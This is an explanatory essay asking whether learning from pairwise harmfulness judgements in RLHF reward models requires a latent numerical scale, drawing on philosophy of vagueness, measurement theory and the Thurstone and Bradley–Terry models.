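# Whether learning from pairwise judgements of vague qualities needs an underlying numerical scale

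## What are pairwise judgements, and what would a latent scale be?

In a pairwise judgement, someone compares two items on one quality and picks the one that has more of it, such as the heavier of two stones or the better of two essays. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect such judgements about their models' responses and use them in training. The usual method assumes that every response has a hidden number, its position on a latent scale, and that people's choices depend on the differences between these numbers, with some noise. This assumption is uncontroversial for the weight of stones, but it is much less obvious that such a number exists for a quality like harmfulness.

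Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with robbing a bank. Response A refuses and calls the user a moron. Response B is polite and mentions, among some generalities, the time of day when branches tend to hold the most cash. An annotator, someone paid to compare responses, is asked which is more harmful and picks B. The record of her judgement contains the user's request, the two responses, and a label marking B as the more harmful one. It doesn't include how harmful each response was, or whether either was harmful at all.

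### From choices to a trained model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gathered judgements in this way at the AI company Anthropic. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. Others did "red teaming", trying to provoke bad behaviour such as toxic language or help with a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red teaming.

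The interface did let workers express how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded every comparison at the weakest setting and ignored the strength of the rest, so that each became a bare choice of equal weight, with no ties. A rough indication of the size of each gap was therefore at hand and went unused. Whatever distances between responses turn up later in the process come from the pattern of many choices, together with the assumptions of the statistical model. (Absolute ratings are the obvious alternative, and the team behind Google's LaMDA model, as Bai and colleagues note, collected those instead.)

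The researchers also deliberately left the word "harmful" largely to the workers, who could interpret it "as they see fit". For red teaming, workers were asked to make the assistant say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, which gives a direction but hardly settles whether an insult is more harmful than a hint about cash. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and they hoped that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of tight quality control. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that such a hands-off approach invites inconsistency and dilutes ethical standards. The complaint about standards is fair, but the approach makes the 2022 work a good test case for the latent scale. Workers had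 no rubric with points for each kind of harm, so any scale has to come from their choices.

Training then has two stages. In the first, a network learns to give each response a single score. Bai and colleagues call this network a preference model, though it is more commonly called a reward model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already described the design, which is a language model with an extra component that outputs one number at the end of the text. For each pair, training adjusts the network so that the better response (in red teaming, the one the worker did not pick) scores higher than the worse one. The size of the adjustment depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. After training on many thousands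 of pairs, the network can also score responses that nobody has compared.

In the second stage, the language model writes responses to many prompts, and the reward model scores each response. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, then shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

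After the 2022 pipeline, Anthropic used a language model in place of annotators to judge harmlessness. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote its prompt, which begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Anthropic now also uses a constitution, a document about how its model Claude should behave, at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data. The 2022 pipeline is therefore a historical example, but it is still the clearest example of how choices are turned into scores.

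### What kind of quality harmfulness is

Three properties of harmfulness are easy to confuse, and each makes a different kind of trouble.

Harmfulness is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Égré's *Vagueness* (2026) describes these as doubtful cases that produce competing verdicts and ambivalent judgements, such as whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Response B looks like such a case. One annotator might call the remark about cash harmful, another might say anyone could guess it, and a third might waver. More facts about the response may not help, because the doubt is about where "harmful" begins.

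Harmfulness is also gradable, meaning that one thing can be more harmful than another. The linguistic sign is that "harmful" has a comparative. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, use the same test to classify "healthy" as gradable, since one person can be healthier than another. A word can be vague without passing this test. "Vehicle" has no ordinary comparative, but Égré cites experiments in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle and were inconsistent in their own answers.

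Finally, harmfulness is multidimensional. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call an adjective multidimensional when its application depends on several underlying respects, as health depends on the heart, the muscles and bones, freedom from disease and so on. For harm, these include how severe it is, how likely it is and how many people it affects. The insult in response A is almost certain to harm one person slightly. The hint in response B will probably do no harm, but if it contributes to a robbery, it will seriously harm everyone in the branch. "Tall" is vague and gradable but depends only on height. Eligibility for a driving licence may depend on age, residence and a test, but it is neither vague nor gradable, because an applicant either meets the conditions or does not.

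An advantage of asking for pairwise judgements is that the vagueness of the word "harmful" affects them little. We can see which of two people is taller without knowing where "tall" begins, and an annotator can likewise judge whether A is more harmful than B without deciding whether either is harmful.

Multidimensionality is a harder problem because it can make the comparison itself vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine Bill, whose muscles and bones are in excellent shape and whose heart is mediocre, and a long series of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the Suzy before her. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there seems to be no particular Suzy at whom the judgement changes. Similarly, if the insult in the bank example gets a little crueller at each step, response A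 eventually becomes the more harmful of the two, but an annotator would struggle to say at which step. Her choices in the middle of the series have the same weight in the dataset as her choices at the ends, provided she reports more than the weakest preference.

People also disagree with each other. Askell and colleagues noted that what counts as harmful, "and to what degree", varies with the person, the culture and the context. Two annotators who fully understand both responses may still disagree about whether a small but certain harm is worse than a large but unlikely one.

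### Order, intervals and zero

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, remark that it seems possible to represent a variable with numbers when people have a clear sense of "greater than". The standard vocabulary for describing how much those numbers mean comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* includes his classification.

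On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Finishing places in a race are an example. The first three runners are placed 1, 2 and 3 even if the winner beat the runner-up by a hundredth of a second and the runner-up beat the third runner by a minute. The labels 1, 5 and 70 would record the same order.

On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful too. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. The same two temperatures are 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit, and 68 is not twice 50.

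Length also has a meaningful zero, which is no length at all. Two metres is therefore twice one metre, and the ratio is the same in inches. Stevens called this a ratio scale.

In the bank example, an ordinal scale of harmfulness only ranks B above A. An interval scale also lets us compare the gap between A and B with the gap between B and a complete plan for the robbery. To say that B is twice as harmful as A, we would need a scale with a meaningful zero.

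A latent scale of the usual kind claims more than an order, because the gaps do work: the larger the gap between two responses, the more lopsided the predicted choices. It has no meaningful zero. Since adding a constant to every score changes nothing, the zero of a reward model is as arbitrary as that of Celsius, and Bai and colleagues accordingly remark that the scores are "not directly meaningful" and look at differences instead. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make a related point as an ethical criticism: the less harmful of two responses may still be harmful. Equally, the more harmful of two may be entirely innocuous. To connect the scores with the plain word "harmful", someone has to bring in another kind of judgement. Bai and colleagues did so as a check, with a set of dialogues that carried yes-or-no labels, and found that the utterances with the label "harmful" had markedly lower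 scores. (Low scores are bad here.)

If a flat refusal counts as zero on a scale of harm, it is not clear where to put a response that also prevents harm. Bai and colleagues come close to treating refusal as zero when they suggest that, if refusing is the least harmful behaviour, it is probably easy to learn and hard to improve on. They also describe a response that explains why the request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. If such a response to a request for help with a robbery prevents the robbery, it might belong at zero with the refusal or somewhere beyond it.

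Psychologists had a version of this dispute long before language models existed. In 1860 Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation from the smallest differences people could notice between pairs of stimuli, such as two sounds, assuming that each difference was an equal step. The physicist Norman Campbell later replied that psychologists had shown only that people can put sensations in a consistent order, and that order alone does not justify adding sensations or taking their ratios. A reward model also depends on an assumption, though a different one, about how to infer gaps from choices, so Campbell's objection applies to it too.

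### Three questions in one

To ask whether learning from pairwise judgements "needs" an underlying scale is to ask at least three things:

1. Does harmfulness itself come in amounts, as weight does?
2. Must a statistical model of the comparisons posit a score for each response?
3. Does the use that someone makes of the model call for a number, or would an order do?

People who argue about latent scales often slide from one of these to another, and the answers need not agree.

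The Mohs scale ranks the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by a pairwise test of which scratches which, and equal steps on it don't represent equal differences in hardness. The Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods do measure hardness on a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out. So hardness comes in amounts, but a model that only records or predicts scratch tests can use a ranking and leave those amounts out.

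Researchers can also train a network to score a quality that doesn't come in amounts. Askell and colleagues trained networks to distinguish Python functions that pass their tests from functions that fail. Passing is all or nothing, although they observe that code quality seems more like a continuum. They arranged the data as pairs and trained the same kind of scoring network as for human preferences, because using a single architecture made it easier to study transfer between tasks. They acknowledged that predicting "correct" or "incorrect" directly would suit such data better. Such a scoring network can give quite different scores to two functions that both pass. A reward model's scores for harmfulness are therefore not evidence that harmfulness comes in amounts.

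A developer who generates two drafts and shows the user the less harmful one needs only the comparison. Reinforcement learning of the 2022 kind also needs numerical scores, because it averages them. If three possible responses score 0, 1 and 2, where higher is better, a language model that always gives the middle response averages 1, and so does one that alternates between the best and the worst. If the worst score drops to −10, the order of the responses stays the same, but the alternating model's average falls to −4 and training will favour the model that always gives the middle response. Bai and colleagues had such changes in mind when they admitted that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, apart from precedent and simplicity, and suggested that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more strongly. Someone who doubts that harmfulness comes in amounts still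 has to supply numbers for this kind of training, and so has to decide how much worse to count the worst responses.

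## Does “more harmful than” presuppose amounts of harm?

An annotator who marks the hint about cash as more harmful than the insult is using a comparative, and comparatives seem to compare amounts. The heavier of two stones has more weight, so the more harmful of two responses should have more harm. Linguists disagree about whether comparatives compare amounts, even for "tall". If they do, a latent scale may already be part of what the annotator means; otherwise, the people who model her choices have added it.

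On the degree account, a gradable adjective relates a thing to a degree on a scale. Max Cresswell gave the account a precise form in 1976, and Arnim von Stechow, Christopher Kennedy and others developed it. Suppose a third response to the would-be robber sets out a complete plan. "The plan is more harmful than the hint" is true if the plan's degree of harmfulness is higher than the hint's. "The hint is harmful" compares the hint's degree with a standard that shifts with the conversation. Kennedy's example, in *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions* (1999), is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was expensive compared with dog food or a used Volvo but cheap for a trip to another planet.

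Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, argues that the meaning of the comparative should come from the meaning of the plain adjective, because "taller" consists of "tall" plus an ending, and the plain adjective is the simpler form across a wide variety of languages. In his account, the plain adjective sorts a comparison class, roughly the set of things under discussion, into things it is definitely true of, things it is definitely false of, and a gap of undecided cases. This sorting does not use degrees.

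The linguist and logician Robert van Rooij sides with Klein, partly because comparing comes before measuring. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij (2011) points out that a child can observe that John is taller than Mary before she can count or use a tape measure. Most nineteenth-century economists called things "useful" even though they strongly disbelieved that usefulness had a precise measure. Harmfulness seems more like usefulness than like height in this respect.

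### Building the order from the plain word

Suppose someone considers only the plan and the hint, and calls the plan harmful and the hint not harmful. She then considers only the hint and a polite refusal, and calls the hint harmful and the refusal not harmful. She has changed her verdict on the hint without making a mistake, just as a toy block can count as tall beside a shorter block and short once taller ones are added. Klein's rule is that x is more harmful than y if "harmful" is true of x and false of y in at least one comparison class. So the plan is more harmful than the hint, and the hint is more harmful than the refusal.

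It doesn't yet follow that the plan is more harmful than the refusal. For that, Klein puts two constraints on the use of the plain word:

- If x is more harmful than y, then in any class that contains both, "harmful" may be true of y only if it is true of x, and false of x only if it is false of y.
- If some class separates two things, then any class that contains both must have at least one member that is harmful and at least one that is not.

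When all three responses are in one class, at least one must be harmful. If the refusal is harmful, the hint must be too, and if the hint is harmful, so is the plan. The plan is therefore harmful in any case. At least one response must also be not harmful, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that this always includes the refusal. Since "harmful" is true of the plan and false of the refusal, the plan is more harmful than the refusal. This orders the three responses without using numbers or degrees.

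The constraints do not have to assume an order from the start. Kennedy states the consistency requirement in terms of an order that the things already have, and if Klein needed that order, the plain word would not come first. However, van Rooij (2011), in *Implicit versus explicit comparatives*, cites a result that Johan van Benthem published in 1982. Van Benthem derives an order from constraints that mention only which things the word applies to in which classes. For instance, if the word applies to one thing but not another in one class, no class may reverse this.

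Klein's account suits pairwise judgement rather well, because an annotator comparing two responses has a comparison class of two. She can pick the harmful one of the pair without judging how much harm either contains.

### Safe Volvos and dangerous Fiats

Kennedy's main objection to Klein's account comes from pairs of opposites. "The space telescope is longer than it is wide" is acceptable, but "A Volvo is safer than a Fiat is dangerous" is strange. For sentences with two adjectives, Klein's account uses modifiers such as "very" and "fairly". The Volvo sentence is true if some modifier gives a true sentence about the Volvo and a false one about the Fiat. So if the Volvo is very safe and the Fiat is not very dangerous, the sentence is true, and the account does not explain why it sounds odd.

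The sentence has one acceptable reading, on which the Volvo exceeds the usual standard of safety by more than the Fiat exceeds the usual standard of danger. This reading implies that the Volvo is safe and the Fiat is dangerous. Klein's rule also fails to capture this implication, because the modifier that makes the sentence true need not match the usual standards.

To fix this, Kennedy treats degrees as intervals. The Volvo's safety runs from the bottom of the scale up to the Volvo's position, while the Fiat's danger runs from the Fiat's position to the top. These two kinds of interval belong to different ordered sets, so neither can exceed the other, and the sentence has no truth value.

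Van Rooij, in *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*, responds to the more general complaint that Klein's account would make every comparison between two adjectives meaningful. He replies that a modifier need not be defined for every adjective, and that a comparison makes sense only when the modifiers are defined for both adjectives. This removes the false prediction, but Kennedy had already remarked that banning comparisons between opposites by stipulation would explain nothing. Van Rooij allows for such a ban without explaining why it should apply to opposites, so Kennedy seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

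Kennedy's account supports the existence of amounts of harm less than it seems to. To explain the odd sentences, Kennedy needs only points in a fixed order and a distinction between intervals from below and intervals from above. The distances between the points matter only for the acceptable reading, which compares one excess with another. And even if a theory of the word "harmful" correctly described how speakers represent harm, harm itself might not have that structure.

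### Degrees made out of comparisons

Someone who believes in degrees of harmfulness still has to explain what they are. According to Klein, Cresswell constructs them from comparisons, so that the hint's degree is the collection of everything neither more nor less harmful than the hint. Klein objects that this is circular, since degrees were meant to explain "more harmful than" and the definition uses it. He doesn't object to the construction if the comparative is explained without degrees, and his own account produces almost the same degrees as a by-product.

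Suppose an annotator judges two refusals equally harmful, two hints equally harmful but more harmful than the refusals, and one plan the most harmful of the five responses. Cresswell's construction gives three ordered degrees. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 fit all her comparisons, but so do 0, 1 and 70, so the comparisons don't determine how far apart the degrees are. Van Rooij therefore classes the result as an ordinal scale, which has less structure than degree theorists usually assume.

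Differences in length are meaningful because we can combine objects as well as compare them. If we lay two rods end to end, the combined length is the sum of the two, and copies of one rod make a ruler. Harm has no obvious equivalent to laying rods end to end. Two hints in one response may be no worse than one if they repeat each other, or they may together form a plan.

Another way to get an interval scale is to ask people to compare differences directly, for example whether the plan exceeds the hint in harmfulness by more than the hint exceeds the refusal. If the answers satisfy certain consistency conditions, they fix the ratios between the gaps. The preference strengths that Bai and colleagues collected and then ignored were a crude form of such answers, as are ordinary phrases like "much more harmful" and "a bit more harmful". When such phrases occur in comparisons between two adjectives,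 Van Rooij takes them as a sign of at least an interval scale with inexact numbers.

### Differences too small to notice

Cresswell's construction works only if ties are transitive. Two responses tie if neither is more harmful than the other. If one response ties with a second, and the second ties with a third, then the first and third must also tie. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described the semiorder, a kind of order in which ties need not be transitive.

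Imagine three versions of the insult in response A, placed at 10, 10.6 and 11.2 on some scale of cruelty, and readers who notice only differences greater than 1. They see no difference between the mild and the middle version, or between the middle and the harsh one. The mild and harsh versions are 1.2 apart, and that they do notice. So "not noticeably crueller than" holds at each step up the chain and fails between its ends. ("Noticeably crueller than" does carry over, because differences above the threshold only grow when we add them.)

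A semiorder also has to meet conditions that hold on any scale with a fixed threshold. If x is noticeably crueller than y, and y is noticeably crueller than z, then any fourth insult must be noticeably milder than x or noticeably crueller than z. On such a scale, x and z are more than two thresholds apart, so no insult can be within one threshold of both. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that comparisons among finitely many items form a semiorder exactly when some assignment of numbers and a fixed threshold reproduces them.

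The full order can often be recovered from noticeable differences. Readers can't directly tell the harsh insult from the middle one, but only the harsh one is noticeably crueller than the mild one, so it ranks above the middle one. Van Rooij works through the same chain with three people's heights and uses this method of Luce's to derive "taller than" from "significantly taller than". The method needs a suitable third item for every close pair.

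Van Rooij connects semiorders to vagueness because vague words tolerate small differences. If one insult is harmful and another is not noticeably milder, it seems wrong to call only the first harmful. Applied repeatedly along a gradual enough series from a savage insult to a pleasantry, this principle would make the pleasantry count as harmful too, which is the sorites paradox. If indistinguishability always carried over from neighbour to neighbour, the first and last members would be indistinguishable, so no such series could exist. Such series evidently do exist, so van Rooij needs an order in which unnoticeable steps can add up to a noticeable difference.

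The semiorder doesn't dissolve the paradox by itself. Van Rooij sketches two remedies, with some sympathy for both. We could weaken the principle, so that after calling one insult harmful we must not call its neighbour "not harmful" but may leave it undecided. Or we could accept that a vague word is out of place in a comparison class that has no noticeable gap anywhere. A pair of almost identical insults is such a class, and if an annotator must choose between them, her choice says little about harm. Bai and colleagues presumably removed many such pairs when they discarded the weakest preferences. (Real annotators also waver from one occasion to the next, so tests on their choices need probabilistic versions of these conditions.)

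### Several criteria at once

The problems so far come from people's limited ability to tell similar cases apart, but harmfulness raises another that finer discrimination wouldn't solve. Klein calls an adjective linear if its comparative is always definitely true or false, as "taller" is for any two people. "Clever" is nonlinear because it has several criteria. If Sue is better with numbers, Dick is better with people, and there is no accepted way to weigh the two skills, then in Klein's view "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. It becomes true if the conversation narrows to numbers and false if it narrows to people.

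The insult and the hint are in the same position. If only likelihood matters, the insult is more harmful, and if only severity matters, the hint is. Klein distinguishes this from a tie, because two things are equally clever only if no sharpening of the criteria would rank one above the other, and here almost any sharpening would.

An annotator's reports can show whether she has a tie of this sort or just can't notice a small difference. Suppose she ranks three hints, each noticeably more useful to a robber than the one before, and cannot rank the insult against any of them. A semiorder rules this out, because the insult would have to be noticeably less harmful than the most useful hint or noticeably more harmful than the least useful one. Her judgements therefore can't come from a single scale that she perceives imprecisely, but they could easily come from two criteria with no agreed weighting.

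Getting a full order requires combining the criteria. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat this as a voting problem in which each dimension, such as severity or likelihood, is a voter who ranks the items. This raises a difficulty, because Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Van Rooij, who draws the same analogy, looks to a solution from welfare economics, which is to make comparisons between voters. If we can say that this response is more severe than that one is likely, we can rank responses by their worst dimension. If differences are also comparable across dimensions, we can add up weighted scores.

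An annotator who weighs severity by likelihood reports only an order, but she needs something like amounts of severity to arrive at it. Suppose the insult is certain to do 1 unit of harm, and the hint has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a robbery that does 500 units. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 1 for the insult and 0.5 for the hint, so the insult is more harmful. If the robbery does 5,000 units instead, the hint scores 5 and is more harmful. In both cases the robbery is worse than the insult and less likely, so the rankings by severity and by likelihood haven't changed.

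### Can comparatives run in a circle?

Some ways of combining criteria don't give an order at all. Let x be more harmful than y if it is worse on most dimensions. Suppose the ranking from worst to mildest is x, y, z for severity, y, z, x for likelihood and z, x, y for the number of people affected. Then x is more harmful than y, y than z, and z than x. (Majority voting among several judges can produce the same cycle.)

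The philosopher John Broome would reply that such a rule cannot be what "more harmful than" means. In *Weighing Lives* (2004) he maintains that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic, so for any F, if x is more F than y and y is more F than z, then x is more F than z. He thinks someone who denies this for "better" is no longer using the word as a comparative.

Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "better than", all things considered, may not be transitive. His best-known cases are long spectra. A version about harm would begin with a response that causes one person years of agony. The next response causes slightly less intense suffering to far more people, and seems more harmful. After enough of these steps, the last response causes a vast number of people a mosquito bite each. Every step seemed to increase the harm, yet many people will not accept that the bites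 are more harmful than the agony. Temkin's diagnosis is that the considerations relevant to a comparison can depend on which alternatives we compare. Harming more people makes up for a small loss of intensity between neighbours in the spectrum, but not for the large loss between its ends.

Broome distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and the spectrum depends on such intuitions. That seems a fair reason to doubt the last comparison, but it doesn't independently support the claim about logic. On Klein's account, if three responses in one comparison class formed a cycle and any one of them were harmful, all three would have to be, leaving none that was not harmful. Klein's constraints therefore exclude cycles. A follower of Temkin has to reject those constraints for "harmful", and could do so by arguing that changing the comparison class changes what matters.

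On a latent scale, A cannot be above B, B above C, and C above A. If Broome is right, an annotator whose judgements form such a cycle has made a mistake or changed her criteria between questions. But Temkin's view allows that she judged every pair correctly, in which case a model that gives each response one score must get at least one pair wrong.

### Neither more harmful nor equally harmful

Ruth Chang doesn't dispute transitivity, but she questions whether "more", "less" and "equally" are the only options. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative. They aren't equally creative either, because then a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, and he doesn't seem to be. Chang argues that the two are still comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than some dreadful sculptor, and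 we can imagine improving that sculptor in small steps until he reaches Michelangelo's level. She finds it implausible that one small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. The insult and the hint might plausibly be on a par too.

Broome had already proposed another account of such cases in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). Imagine a series like that of Bill and the Suzys, in which increasingly useful hints are each compared with the same insult. On his account, it is indeterminate in the middle of the series which is more harmful, so the claim that the hint is more harmful and the claim that the insult is more harmful are both neither true nor false. Chang's argument needs both claims to be false for some hints.

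Broome's reading fits Klein's treatment of "clever" well, and it is the better of the two for anyone who wants a scale. If the trouble is vagueness, each acceptable way of making "harmful" precise may put all the responses in a single order, and using a latent scale amounts to choosing one of those ways, somewhat arbitrarily. If the insult and the hint are on a par, no weighting is missing, and a scale that puts one above the other misdescribes them. An annotator's hesitation doesn't show which reading is right, because she would hesitate in either case.

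### Order without quantity

Even if harmfulness ordered all responses perfectly, with no cycles or gaps, Joel Michell would argue that this does not make it a quantity. In *The Psychometricians' Fallacy* (2009), he accuses the designers of mental tests of inferring that an attribute is quantitative because it is ordered. A quantity has amounts that add, so the difference between two levels is itself an amount that can be compared with other differences. Michell considers it an empirical question whether an attribute has this structure, and he complains that psychologists have mostly assumed the answer.

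The step from a refusal to an insult adds hurt feelings, and the step from an insult to a plan for robbery adds danger to people's lives. We may be sure of the order and still have no reason to think that the two steps are different amounts of the same thing. Michell's point that the steps may have no size is stronger than the worry about Cresswell's degrees, which was that the comparisons didn't show how large the steps were.

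He does think the question can be tested. One method is conjoint measurement, which Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. It looks for additive structure in how people order combinations of two factors. For harm, one could vary severity and likelihood separately and ask annotators to rank the combinations. If a broken arm is worse than a bruise when both are certain, it should also be worse when both are equally unlikely, and further conditions like this would have to hold before the gaps between harms were meaningful. The comparisons in the 2022 dataset come from free conversations in which nobody controlled either factor, so they don't test this.

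## How do the standard models turn comparisons into scores?

The standard models infer the gap between two responses' scores from how consistently annotators choose between them. If almost every annotator picks the hint about cash as more harmful than the insult, the model gives the two very different scores, and if the choices split nearly evenly, it gives them similar scores. A response wins a comparison when the annotator judges it less harmful, so high scores are good, as in a reward model.

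### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model for judgements of such things as weights, shades of grey, handwriting and children's drawings. He started from the fact that a person may answer differently when judging the same pair twice, and concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value. In his model, the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment.

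Suppose the impressions of the insult, A, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean s(A), and those of the hint, B, follow one with mean s(B). Both have standard deviation d, and they vary independently. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal. Its mean is s(A) − s(B), and because the variances add up to 2d², its standard deviation is d√2. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so the preference probability is

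P(A beats B) = Φ( [s(A) − s(B)] / d√2 )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, choose the unit of the scale so that d√2 equals 1, which leaves P(A beats B) = Φ(s(A) − s(B)). The link function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability, is then simply Φ. To estimate the gap from data, we put the observed share of wins in place of the probability and apply Φ in reverse.

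Thurstone called this simple version Case V. His general formula lets each item have its own spread and the two impressions in a pair be correlated. For example, someone in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting samples, while an unusually fine sample may make the one beside it look worse. But a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than observed proportions, so he had to simplify.

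Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct". For a single observer, he defined it as whatever spacing of the items makes the observer's impressions normally distributed, so normality was part of the definition rather than an assumption about an existing scale. The definition can still be tested, because a spacing that works for one item must also work for its neighbours. For a group of judges, he had to assume normality. He thought this was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. Annotators may well be split in this way if they disagree about whether an insult that is certain to happen is worse than a robbery that is unlikely to.

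### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that reward models use in 1952. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, they had independently rediscovered a method that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described in 1928 for rating chess players. Each item has a positive strength, π, and

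P(A beats B) = π(A) / [π(A) + π(B)]

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. If we define the score s as the natural logarithm of π, the same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, and it replaces Thurstone's Φ as the link function.

In the model, the odds of A beating B are π(A)/π(B), so multiplying the odds of A against B by the odds of B against C gives the odds of A against C.

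Fluctuating impressions can also produce this model if they follow a different distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 rationale by W. A. Thompson and J. Singh, who treated an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, it tends towards a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest stimulus, it tends in many cases towards the lopsided Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two Gumbel impressions with equal spread follows the logistic curve exactly. An annotator who judges a response by its worst sentence might be closer to the second case.

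Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without any impressions. His choice axiom is about choices from sets of any size. It requires that removing some options leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose annotators pick the least harmful of three responses, where C is the complete plan for a robbery. They pick A nine times in thirteen, B three times and C once. If we take C away, the axiom gives

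P(A from A and B) = P(A from all three) / [P(A from all three) + P(B from all three)] = 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each response's share of the three-way choice as its strength. Multiplying all the shares by the same positive number would leave the pairwise probabilities unchanged, so 9, 3 and 1 work as well as 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions but accepted that complex ones, in which people first sort the options into categories, might violate it. The axiom can also give implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose insult A beats hint B in 75% of comparisons, and we add a second insult that differs from A by one word. When annotators choose among all three, the axiom implies shares of 3/7 for each insult and 1/7 for the hint. But annotators who prefer an insult to a hint would presumably divide their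 votes between the two insults, leaving the hint with its original quarter. The pairwise choices would still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with strengths 3, 3 and 1. So the axiom is sufficient for the pairwise formula, but someone modelling only pairs doesn't have to assume that it holds for larger sets.

### From 75% and 75% to 90%

Suppose annotators judge A less harmful than B in 75% of comparisons, and B less harmful than C in 75%. Both models predict how often they will judge A less harmful than C. They turn each percentage into a gap between two scores, add the gaps, and convert the total back into a percentage.

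| Step | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B, from 75% | ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.099 | Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674 |
| Gap between B and C, from 75% | 1.099 | 0.674 |
| Gap between A and C | 2.197 | 1.349 |
| Predicted share of wins for A over C | σ(2.197) = 90% | Φ(1.349) = 91.1% |

Odds make the logistic calculation easy to do mentally. Multiplying 3 to 1 by 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

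The two predictions are so close that data will rarely distinguish them. Even if both 75% figures were exact, annotators would have to judge A against C about 2,800 times for the predictions to differ by two standard errors. In conversations like those Bai and colleagues collected, a pair usually gets one judgement. The links differ more for lopsided pairs because, as Tsukida and Gupta note, the logistic curve has fatter tails. After four steps of 75% instead of two, the logistic link predicts an upset about once in 82 comparisons and the normal link about once in 290.

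The assumption of equal spread matters more than the choice of curve. Suppose impressions of the plan vary twice as much as those of the other two responses, perhaps because annotators disagree about whether it would work. Under Thurstone's more general formula, the gap between B and C is then larger than the gap between A and B, even though both comparisons give 75%, because noisier impressions require a larger gap to produce the same consistency. The prediction for A against C falls to 86%. The two 75% figures therefore imply equal steps in harmfulness only if we assume equal noise.

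### What training does to the scores

A reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to scores that a neural network computes from the text. These single-score models are still the usual choice. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, call the Bradley–Terry version the standard formulation and observe that most pipelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback ultimately rely on one number per response. The main alternative is the generative reward model, which writes its judgement as text. *RRC* (2026) lists the two as the mainstream types. According to *CAMEL* (2026), single-score models are efficient and stable but hard to interpret, whereas generative judges need more computation the more text they write.

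If r is the network's score for a response to a given prompt, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )

and training minimises the average over all comparisons. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the model gave the winner 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave the winner only 10%, the loss is 2.30.

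A gradient step changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. To see the effect, treat the scores as numbers that training can move directly. If p is the probability that the model gave to the winner, one step raises the winner's score by a small multiple of 1 − p and lowers the loser's by the same amount. With a multiple of 0.1 and equal scores, the winner gains 0.05 and the loser loses 0.05. If the model had already given the winner 90%, each score moves by only 0.01, and if it had given the winner 10%, each moves by 0.09. (In a real network the same weights score every response, so a comparison between two insults also shifts the scores of insults that nobody has compared.)

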